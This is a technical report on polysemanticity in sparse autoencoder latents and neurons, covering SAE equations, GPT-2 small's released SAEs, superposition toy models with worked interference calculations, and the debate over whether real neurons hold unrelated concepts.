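# Polysemanticity in sparse autoencoder features: how it arises, how to annotate it, and what it means for small models such as GPT-2

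## Neurons, latents and what it means to have several meanings

A unit in a neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The distinction matters in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers explain what a network computes by breaking its internal activity into parts, because such explanations need parts with a consistent meaning. Since 2023, the usual tool for finding these parts in a language model has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that reconstructs the model's internal activity from a few active units drawn from a large set. Researchers hoped that each unit would stand for one concept, but many do not. The proportion depends a good deal on how polysemanticity is measured.

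Papers often use "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for the thing in the text that the unit supposedly tracks. The open question is whether the two match, so they need separate names. In this report, a latent is a unit of the SAE, and a concept is a property of text that a person could name, such as "plural noun" or "legal writing".

### Inside GPT-2 small

Much of the public work on SAEs uses GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from OpenAI. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector, so the residual stream at any depth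 is the running total of what earlier layers have contributed.

Each MLP block contains 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864 in the model. At each token, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a fixed curve that maps most negative values to nearly zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages where its activation is high.

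Often the passages have nothing to do with each other. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons and found one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already described a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite this neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that it is not picking up some subtle shape that cats and cars share. Neurons like this make a network hard to read, because if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

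The leading explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

The 768 coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with them. In a small model they studied, the coordinate that best tracks apostrophes carries different information at different levels of activation. An SAE on the residual stream is therefore a way to look for directions in a space that has no natural units, whereas an SAE on MLP activations, like the one Bricken and colleagues built, offers an alternative to neurons that already exist.

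### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $n$ numbers, 768 in the case of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The SAE has $m$ latents, usually many more than $n$. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, it computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

and training minimises, on average over many tokens,

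$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned vector $\mathbf{b}_d$ from the input and multiplies the result by $W_e$, a matrix with one row for each latent. It then adds an offset for each latent, $\mathbf{b}_e$, and applies ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero. The output $\mathbf{f}$ is a list of $m$ activations, most of them zero.

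The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_d$ is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in proportion to its activation. The dictionary is the full set of latents and their directions.

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$. The columns of $W_d$ must have length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making anything sparser.

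The loss contains no term for meaning. It pays for accurate reconstruction out of little activity, and monosemantic latents are a hoped-for by-product.

A tiny case makes the arithmetic concrete. Take two dimensions and three latents, with $\mathbf{x} = (5, 3)$ and $\mathbf{b}_d = (1, 0)$, so that the subtraction leaves $(4, 3)$. Let the rows of $W_e$ be $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and let $\mathbf{b}_e = (-2, -2, -0.5)$. Then:

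- latent 1 gets $4 - 3 - 2 = -1$, which ReLU turns into 0
- latent 2 gets $-4 + 3 - 2 = -3$, which also becomes 0
- latent 3 gets $3.2 + 1.8 - 0.5 = 4.5$

So $\mathbf{f} = (0, 0, 4.5)$. If the decoder directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, the reconstruction is $4.5 \times (0.8, 0.6) + (1, 0) = (4.6, 2.7)$. The squared error is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the loss is 4.75.

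Latents 1 and 2 with activations of 4 and 3 would rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly, but the loss would be 7. Latent 3 with an activation of 5 would also rebuild it perfectly, with a loss of 5, which is still more than 4.75. The penalty favours one latent over two, as intended, but has the side effect of lowering that latent's activation below its accurate value.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) introduced TopK SAEs for language models. These SAEs drop the L1 penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents at each token, setting the rest to zero. The researcher can then choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. Dropping the penalty also means that active latents are no longer shrunk toward zero. With $k = 1$ and no $\mathbf{b}_e$, latent 3 above would get its full value of 5.

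Most SAE studies of GPT-2 small use the twelve SAEs that Joseph Bloom (2024) released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, one for the residual stream at the input to each layer, rather than training their own. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) calls them the "de-facto reference release". Each has 24,576 latents, 32 times the model's width of 768. Bloom trained them with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The context length was 128 tokens, according to the *0-RES-JB* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents.

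The average number of latents active on a token (L0) is about 12 at layer 0, 50 at layer 6 and 71 at layer 9, so on average a token activates less than 0.3% of the dictionary. A fifth of the latents at layer 0 are dead, meaning they never fire, but there are no dead latents from layer 6 onward. When Bloom replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAE reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer, so the SAEs keep most but not all of what the model uses.

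Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists six sets of SAEs for the model. The main alternative to Bloom's SAEs is OpenAI's TopK family. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses a TopK version with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, as a GPT-2 baseline alongside Bloom's. Results from one family may not hold for the other.

### Several meanings, or something else

If the passages on a latent's Neuronpedia page seem unrelated, the latent may be polysemantic. The passages may also share a word with several senses, fall under one broad concept, or follow no pattern anyone can find.

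A polysemantic latent fires on unrelated concepts, as the citations-and-Korean neuron does. Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposite ideal, a latent that activates only on text with a single real-world property. Even good latents fall short of that. One of the cleanest that Bricken and colleagues found responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% when the latent fires strongly but only 25% when it is barely active. Monosemanticity is therefore a matter of degree, and how monosemantic a latent appears depends on whether weak activations are counted.

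Polysemantic units are easy to confuse with polysemous words because the terms are so similar. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses "polysemantic" for units inside a model and "polysemous" for words with several senses. Its example is "space", which can mean the place where astronauts walk or the gap between teeth. GPT-2 small receives the same token for both senses. A latent that fires on both could represent two unrelated meanings, or it could represent the word itself.

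Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that researchers often mistake polysemy for polysemanticity. They found that 18–36% of the latents active on polysemous words respond about equally to two distinct senses of the same word. Such a latent may have a single meaning, the word form. Their showcase example, latent 5132 at layer 8, is less convincing. It does not distinguish between senses for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", but it also fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it is not detecting the form of any particular word. The GPT-2 SAEs they tested appear to be OpenAI's, though the paper credits Bloom.

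A neuron or latent that represents one broad concept can look polysemantic because the concept's instances vary so much. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that detects dog heads at any angle. A snout in profile looks very different from a face seen from the front, but one short description covers both, so the neuron is not considered polysemantic. Similarly, the Arabic-script latent fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script.

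There are also latents that nobody can interpret. In the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, 292 of 4,096 latents fire on fewer than one example in a million, and almost no latent this rare is interpretable. Bricken and colleagues suspect that SAE training creates these latents and that they correspond to nothing in the model. Bloom reports that very frequent latents, which fire on more than one token in a hundred or even one in ten, also seem mostly uninterpretable, though they help reconstruction a great deal. Latent 5132 is probably one of these frequent latents.

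Strictly, calling a latent polysemantic requires naming at least two concepts it responds to, and failing to find any is not evidence that there are several. In practice, it is hard to tell a neuron with many meanings from one with no identifiable meaning. When an annotator scored neurons from the one-layer model for interpretability, the median neuron got 0 because the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. A neuron with a dozen unrelated meanings would produce the same result.

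### What counts as one concept

Even after sorting out those cases, an annotator has to choose how finely to divide concepts. Bloom shows a latent at layer 5 of GPT-2 small that fires on short stretches of text where someone gives thanks or apologises, and gives it a name containing a capitalised "OR". The latent could be described as representing two concepts, gratitude and apology, or one, acknowledging what one person has done to another. We cannot tell from the activations which description is right.

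Whether a latent counts as monosemantic also depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same language model and compared their latents for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as plain letters and digits. The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, the SAE with 4,096 had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responds more to letters, one responds more to digits, and one fires on base64 that encodes readable text, a pattern the researchers found only by decoding the strings. The single base64 latent in the smallest dictionary looks monosemantic on its own, but comparison with the next dictionary up shows that it arguably combines three meanings. A latent can also be narrower than the concept used to describe it. The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues single out skips many apostrophes, because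 other latents handle the ones in "I'll" and "don't".

Whether a latent counts as polysemantic also depends on the scoring rule, though this is less obvious. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) discusses what happens when researchers match latents to human-annotated attributes. One rule matches each attribute to the single latent that fits it best. If "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" all match the same latent, that latent looks polysemantic. Another rule allows several latents to represent an attribute together. The shared latent then means "yellow" and others supply the body part, so it no longer looks polysemantic, even though the SAE is the same.

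*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines a unit as polysemantic if it is associated with multiple unrelated concepts. Monosemanticity requires that no two concepts share a unit, so there must be at least as many units as concepts. A researcher who keeps splitting concepts into finer ones will eventually have more concepts than latents, and some latent will then fail the monosemanticity test regardless of what the network is doing. The word "unrelated" keeps the definition from being absurd, since without it a unit associated with yellow heads and yellow throats would count as polysemantic. A percentage of polysemantic latents is therefore hard to interpret without the list of concepts used to calculate it.

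Latent 17,491 in Bloom's layer-8 SAE for GPT-2 small shows that how many meanings a latent has depends on how we define the concepts. Its automatic label on Neuronpedia is "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts". Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that it fired strongly on sentences in which one person hands another "the keys", but barely fired when the object was a book, a ball or anything else they tried. If the concept is the word "keys", the latent has one meaning and a bad label. It has two meanings if door keys and encryption keys are separate concepts, but only one if both fall under the concept "things that unlock something".

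## How superposition gives one unit several meanings

Even with an agreed list of concepts, many units respond to more than one of them. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more concepts than its layers have dimensions. A layer with 768 dimensions can fit only 768 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model can use far more concepts than that. If it stores the extra ones along overlapping directions, a unit that reads one direction also picks up a little of the others. Researchers call this false signal "interference".

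### A network small enough to check

Nobody has a list of the concepts inside GPT-2, which makes the hypothesis hard to test there. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data instead, so that they could choose the concepts themselves. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per concept. With probability $S$, the sparsity, a concept is absent and its number is 0. Otherwise it has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector $\mathbf{h}$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

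$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $\mathbf{w}_i$, is the direction for concept $i$. To read the concept back, the network takes the dot product of $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{w}_i$, adds a bias $b_i$ and applies ReLU. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands for how much a real model would gain from knowing about concept $i$.

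Without the ReLU, the network stores only the $m$ most important concepts, because storing more would add more error through interference than it would remove. The ReLU reduces this interference by turning negative false readings into zeros, the correct output for an absent concept, so storing more than $m$ concepts can lower the total error.

The smallest case of superposition has two concepts and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for concepts that are each on with probability $p$ and otherwise off. A network that stores one concept and always reports the other as absent has an average squared error of $p$. If it stores one as $+1$ and the other as $-1$, it fails only when both are on, because they cancel and it misses both. This gives an average error of $2p^2$, which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half.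 The comparison slightly favors sharing, because a network that drops a concept can lower its error to $p(1-p)$ by guessing the concept's average value, which moves the break-even point to one third. This hardly matters for rare concepts. At $p = 0.01$, dropping a concept still produces about 50 times as much error as sharing the dimension.

Trained networks do switch strategy in this way. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions in which to store five concepts of decreasing importance. When the concepts were always present, it stored the top two at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. The transitions look abrupt, and a calculation for the two-concept case confirms that the best arrangement jumps from one form to another as sparsity and importance vary.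 *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the loss of such networks that are tight when concepts are very sparse.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

The five concepts, A to E, are in order around the circle, with directions of length one and 72 degrees between neighbours. The dot product is $\cos 72° = 0.309$ for neighbours and $\cos 144° = -0.809$ for concepts two steps apart. The table gives the reading for each concept before the bias and the ReLU, when the active concepts have strength 1.

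| Active | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| A and B | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| A and C | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only A is active, the ReLU removes the false readings for C and D, which are negative. The false readings for B and E are positive. A bias of −0.309 cancels them but also lowers A's reading to 0.691. Longer directions make it possible to cancel them without lowering A's reading. If every direction has squared length 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, A's reading is $1.447 - 0.447 = 1$ and its neighbours' readings are $1.447 \times 0.309 - 0.447 = 0$. Elhage and colleagues found both longer directions and a slight negative bias in their trained pentagons.

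The fix is exact only at full strength. At half strength A reads 0.276, and below a strength of 0.309 it reads zero, because the bias removes weak true signals along with false ones.

The errors are worse when two concepts are active. With A and B on, the readings for both are 1.447 instead of 1, which identifies the right pair but overstates their strength. With A and C on, the readings for both are zero, while the reading for B, which is absent, is 0.447. No other way of reading the vector would solve this, because the directions of A and C add up to exactly the vector that B alone would produce at strength 0.618. An SAE whose dictionary contained all five true directions would also represent this vector as B, because one latent at 0.618 incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents at 1.

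Superposition works because few inputs contain more than one concept. If each of five concepts is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, 33% of inputs contain exactly one concept, 8% contain two or more, and the rest contain none.

### The same sum at GPT-2's width

In 768 dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly at right angles. If we take one as the first axis, their dot product is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that unit vector's 768 coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/768. The dot product therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$, much smaller than the overlaps of 0.309 and 0.809 in the two-dimensional pentagon.

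Readings become noisy because many concepts are active at once. If $k$ other concepts are active at strength 1, their contributions to a reading partly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/768}$. For 32 active concepts this is 0.204, so the reading for an absent concept will typically be about 0.2 above or below zero.

One of OpenAI's TopK SAEs keeps 32 latents per token. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE on layer 9 of GPT-2 small with an average of 35.7 active latents, which gives 0.216. Bloom's SAEs give 0.125 at layer 0, 0.255 at layer 6 and 0.304 at layer 9. All of these figures are based on counts of latents, though, and nobody knows how many concepts GPT-2 itself has active on a token.

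The estimate also assumes that the directions are random. Training can arrange them better, but this would barely reduce the average overlap. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound on the total overlap between directions. For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, it implies a typical overlap of at least 0.0355, almost the same as the random value of 0.0361. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the directions that GPT-2 and three other model families use to score possible next tokens. The mean squared overlap was roughly one over the width, as for random directions, although the data were noisy. Concepts in the middle layers could be arranged differently from these token directions. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, rarer concepts overlapped more than common ones.

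Training can change which pairs of concepts overlap. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, concepts that never occur together tend to have opposite directions, which lets the ReLU remove the interference. Concepts that often occur together tend to have directions at right angles, or side by side if there is no room for that. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to compress lists of the words present in passages of internet text. They found that interference between words that often occur together can help, since each word's presence raises the reading of the other, which is probably there too. The words' directions then cluster by meaning. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this structural overlap from incidental overlap, which comes from a lack of space.

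So interference in GPT-2 may often be smaller than 0.2 and less random. A false reading will tend to come from a related concept, and an annotator could easily mistake it for another instance of a single broad concept.

The estimate also assumes that all concepts are equally strong and that each has a single direction. In fact, concepts differ in strength, and interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so one concept at strength 5 interferes as much as 25 concepts at strength 1. Some concepts also do not have a single direction. Shi and colleagues point to evidence from language models that some quantities lie along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

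### Why a one-meaning label fails

The hidden vector in the toy model has no neurons, because nothing sets its axes apart from any other directions. Elhage and colleagues created neurons by applying a ReLU to the hidden vector as well, and trained networks with five neurons on ten concepts. When each concept was present at least half the time, every neuron stood for one concept. When concepts were present 5–8% of the time, the best network stored eight of them and all five neurons were polysemantic. At 4% or less, each concept corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons make exactly ten pairs, so each neuron takes part in four concepts. (These were the lowest-loss networks out of 1,000 trained at each setting, but typical ones were often similar.)

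When one of those neurons fires, one of four concepts is probably present. Later layers can use the other neuron in the pair to distinguish them, but an annotator who sees one neuron at a time cannot. If the four concepts are equally common and activate the neuron equally strongly, the top-activating examples are a mixture, and a label that names one concept is right for about a quarter of the firings. If they are equally common but one activates the neuron twice as strongly as the others, that concept fills the list of top examples. A label that names it then fits all the top examples but is still wrong for about three quarters of the firings. Researchers disagree about how well this describes GPT-2's neurons, since some think superposition was misdiagnosed.

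A latent should do better, because it has a direction to itself. Suppose that an SAE's encoder row for concept A is exactly A's direction. Before the bias, the latent reads

$$r = a_A + \sum_{j\neq A} a_j\,(\mathbf{w}_A\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the strength of concept $j$. The first term is what the label describes, and the second is interference.

The harm done by the second term depends on how rare concept A is. If there are 24,576 concepts with random directions, and 32 of them are active on each token at strength 1, then any given concept is active on one token in 768. The next table shows how many concepts have a reading in each range on an average token.

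| Reading | Concepts absent | Concepts present | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 168 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 32% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 83% |
| above 0.9 | 0.1 | 22 | 99% |

An absent concept rarely has a reading as high as 0.5, but so many concepts are absent that they far outnumber the present ones in that range. The encoder bias acts as a cut-off. At 0.7, a latent has few false firings, and most of them are weak. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 removes nearly all the false firings but also misses 10 of the 32 concepts that are present.

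Weak activations are the least reliable because interference is the same size whether concept A is strong, weak or absent. When A has a strength of 1, its signal is five times the typical interference, but at 0.2 the two are equal. Real concepts vary in strength, and their weak instances fall in the range where false readings are most common, unless the bias removes them first. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues fits this pattern, since it is far less specific when barely active, but it comes from a different model and its weak activations could have other causes.

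A list of top-activating examples covers only the bottom row of the table. For automated labelling, O'Neill and colleagues similarly recommend sampling across the range of activations, because a latent may be less specific at some strengths than at others.

When many concepts interfere at once, the weak examples look like noise because a different set of concepts causes each one. But a single strong concept can give the latent a second meaning. With random directions, about 70 other concepts overlap any given one by 0.1 or more. If one of these reaches a strength of 10, it adds at least 1 to the reading, which is as much as A adds at full strength. If that happens regularly, the second meaning shows up even among the latent's strong activations.

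A trained encoder can reduce both problems because its rows need not equal the concept directions and can tilt away from common sources of interference. But O'Neill and colleagues prove that a standard SAE encoder cannot recover every combination of two or more active concepts, even when a slower method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each input could. In GPT-2 small, the encoder computes 24,576 values as linear functions of just 768 numbers, and the single ReLU applied afterward is not enough to overcome that restriction.

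O'Neill and colleagues also tested a more powerful encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o labelled 500 latents from each dictionary, and a second instance used the labels to predict which passages would activate them. The median F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE and 0.83 for one whose encoder had an extra layer. This suggests that a better encoder produces cleaner latents, but the evidence is mixed. An iterative method scored no higher than the ordinary SAE, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to suboptimal training. SAE training also adds faults. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes these to concepts that often occur together, while *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes them to decoder directions that point the wrong way.

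### Other routes to a mixed unit

Superposition explains why concepts have to share dimensions, but not which ones will. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a budgeting problem. They define the capacity of concept $i$ as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

$$C_i = \frac{(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_i)^2}{\sum_j(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2}$$

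A concept at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each concept has a capacity of $1/(1 + 2\times 0.309^2 + 2\times 0.809^2) = 0.4$, so the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions. At the optimum, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every concept that shares dimensions, because otherwise moving capacity from one concept to another would lower the loss.

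In the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solve, a concept gets its own dimension if its importance is above a threshold $\lambda$, which depends on how scarce dimensions are. The network drops the concept if its importance is below $2\lambda/(k-1)$. Between these limits, the concept shares dimensions with others. Here $k$ is the kurtosis of the concept's strength, a measure of how much the strength is concentrated in rare, large values. For a concept that is present with probability $p$ and, when present, is equally likely to have strength $+1$ or $-1$, $k$ is $1/p$. At $p = 0.1$, concepts share dimensions if their importance is between $0.22\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and at $p = 0.01$ the lower limit falls to $0.02\lambda$. If $k$ is 3 or less, no concepts share dimensions. If real models follow a similar rule, the most important concepts will have their own units and moderately important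 ones will share units.

A neuron can also be polysemantic when the concept directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both concepts, but reading along the concept directions separates them perfectly. They therefore define superposition by the angles between concept directions rather than by what neurons respond to.

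Chance is another possible cause. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every concept to have its own. The weights are random at the start of training, so each concept matches one neuron slightly better than the rest. If something in training favours sparse activity, this advantage grows until only that neuron represents the concept. With $m$ neurons, two unrelated concepts have a $1/m$ chance of starting out best matched to the same one, so $n$ concepts produce about $n(n-1)/2m$ such pairs. For 1,000 concepts and the 3,072 neurons of one GPT-2 small MLP block, that would be about 163 pairs. About half of them should last, because one concept raises the neuron's activation and the other lowers it, so a later ReLU can separate them.

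The simplest version of this argument assumes that two concepts are never active together in the training data, so they can share a neuron without interfering with each other. If they did occur together, they would partly cancel, and training would tend to separate them. This tendency may be weak for unrelated concepts, which seldom appear together in real text, but nobody has counted how often they do so in GPT-2.

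Training a model to predict the next token may also encourage polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common concepts that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one concept, the model predicts that concept's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 = 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, which lowers the average loss to $\ln 2 = 0.69$. They also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) likewise treats polysemantic neurons as a natural result of efficient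 encoding, although noise forces a network to give up some of that efficiency for redundancy.

Whether an SAE can help depends on which of these causes is at work, and a list of passages that activate the neuron is not enough to identify the cause. Under superposition, the activation vector usually contains enough information to separate the concepts. An SAE can also separate two concepts that push the same neuron in opposite directions, by using one latent for each direction. But the on-off neuron of Bricken and colleagues gives the same output for both of its concepts, so no SAE trained on its activations could separate them.

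## Do neurons really hold unrelated concepts?

If superposition shapes the neurons of real models, many neurons should respond to unrelated concepts, because concepts that rarely occur together interfere least when they share a neuron. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons mostly do not behave this way. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made famous a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, so he is partly disputing his own evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, SAEs lose one of their main justifications, since researchers turned to them largely because neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to study directly.

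Some researchers still hold the older view. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, attributes polysemantic neurons to superposition. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) also assume that each neuron contributes to several parts of a computation, depending on the context.

### The image model, retrained

The evidence for superposition in the image model InceptionV1 included a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a kind of storage, in which a combination of dog neurons represented the car and later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, which would mean the network was not storing anything there. He also says it was the only circuit of this kind he saw, and he knows of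 no other published example.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the original's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% after retraining. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, rather than mixing more unrelated ones as superposition predicts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

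The retraining left the amount of room unchanged, so it is good evidence that lack of room did not cause the muddle in that layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier with 1,000 categories. On the other side, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that SAEs could break some of the model's polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts. But an SAE can also split a neuron that stands for one broad concept, just as the larger dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues split the base64 latent, so this result fits either account.

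### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things similar to what it already detects, and then things similar to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An annotator who saw only the trained neuron could easily conclude that it had two unrelated meanings. Cammarata followed neurons through training and reports finding this pattern everywhere he has looked.

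This account uses the word "related" loosely. The letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" are linked by the network's training but have different meanings, so a label that names only one of them won't describe the other. A long enough chain of small steps can also connect almost any two concepts, so a chain that researchers observe during training is much better evidence than one they think up after looking at the finished neuron.

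Finding related meanings in one neuron does not rule out superposition either. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on internet text, words that often occur together had overlapping directions, so units in such a network would respond to related things too. Under superposition, those things remain separate concepts and later layers can distinguish between them, whereas under recursive generalization they have become parts of one broader concept.

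### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Neurons in most recent language models work differently from those in GPT-2. Each takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate $g$ and a second value $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

SiLU is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. With $g = 3$ and $u = -2$, the activation is −5.7. With $g = -3$ and the same $u$, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is 0.3. These neurons can be strongly positive or negative, whereas a GPT-2 neuron is never strongly negative. Researchers therefore often treat the two signs as separate "poles" and ask what each one responds to.

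In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain another 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

He contrasts these figures with much lower ones from 2023, when the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 for interpretability and an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in a large version of GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of the model's roughly 307,000 neurons.

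The 1.7% and the 90% measure different things, so the gap between them exaggerates the change. To capture half the variance, an explanation has to predict how strongly a neuron fires, which is harder than finding that it has one main job. The audit also counts poles rather than neurons. If the 90% applied independently to each pole, both poles would have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

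Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how far down into the weak activations one looks and on "what you view as 'one thing'". For example, his Titanic neuron also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the era. In his experience, counting weaker activations mostly adds related things like these. The audit can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. He kept a rough number in the essay partly because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

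So the 90% figure describes strong activations better than weak ones. This matters because a unit affected by interference also looks most like it represents a single concept when it activates strongly.

### Which firings matter to the model

One defence of ignoring weak activations is that the model hardly uses them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A "shared" expert also runs on every token. At each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

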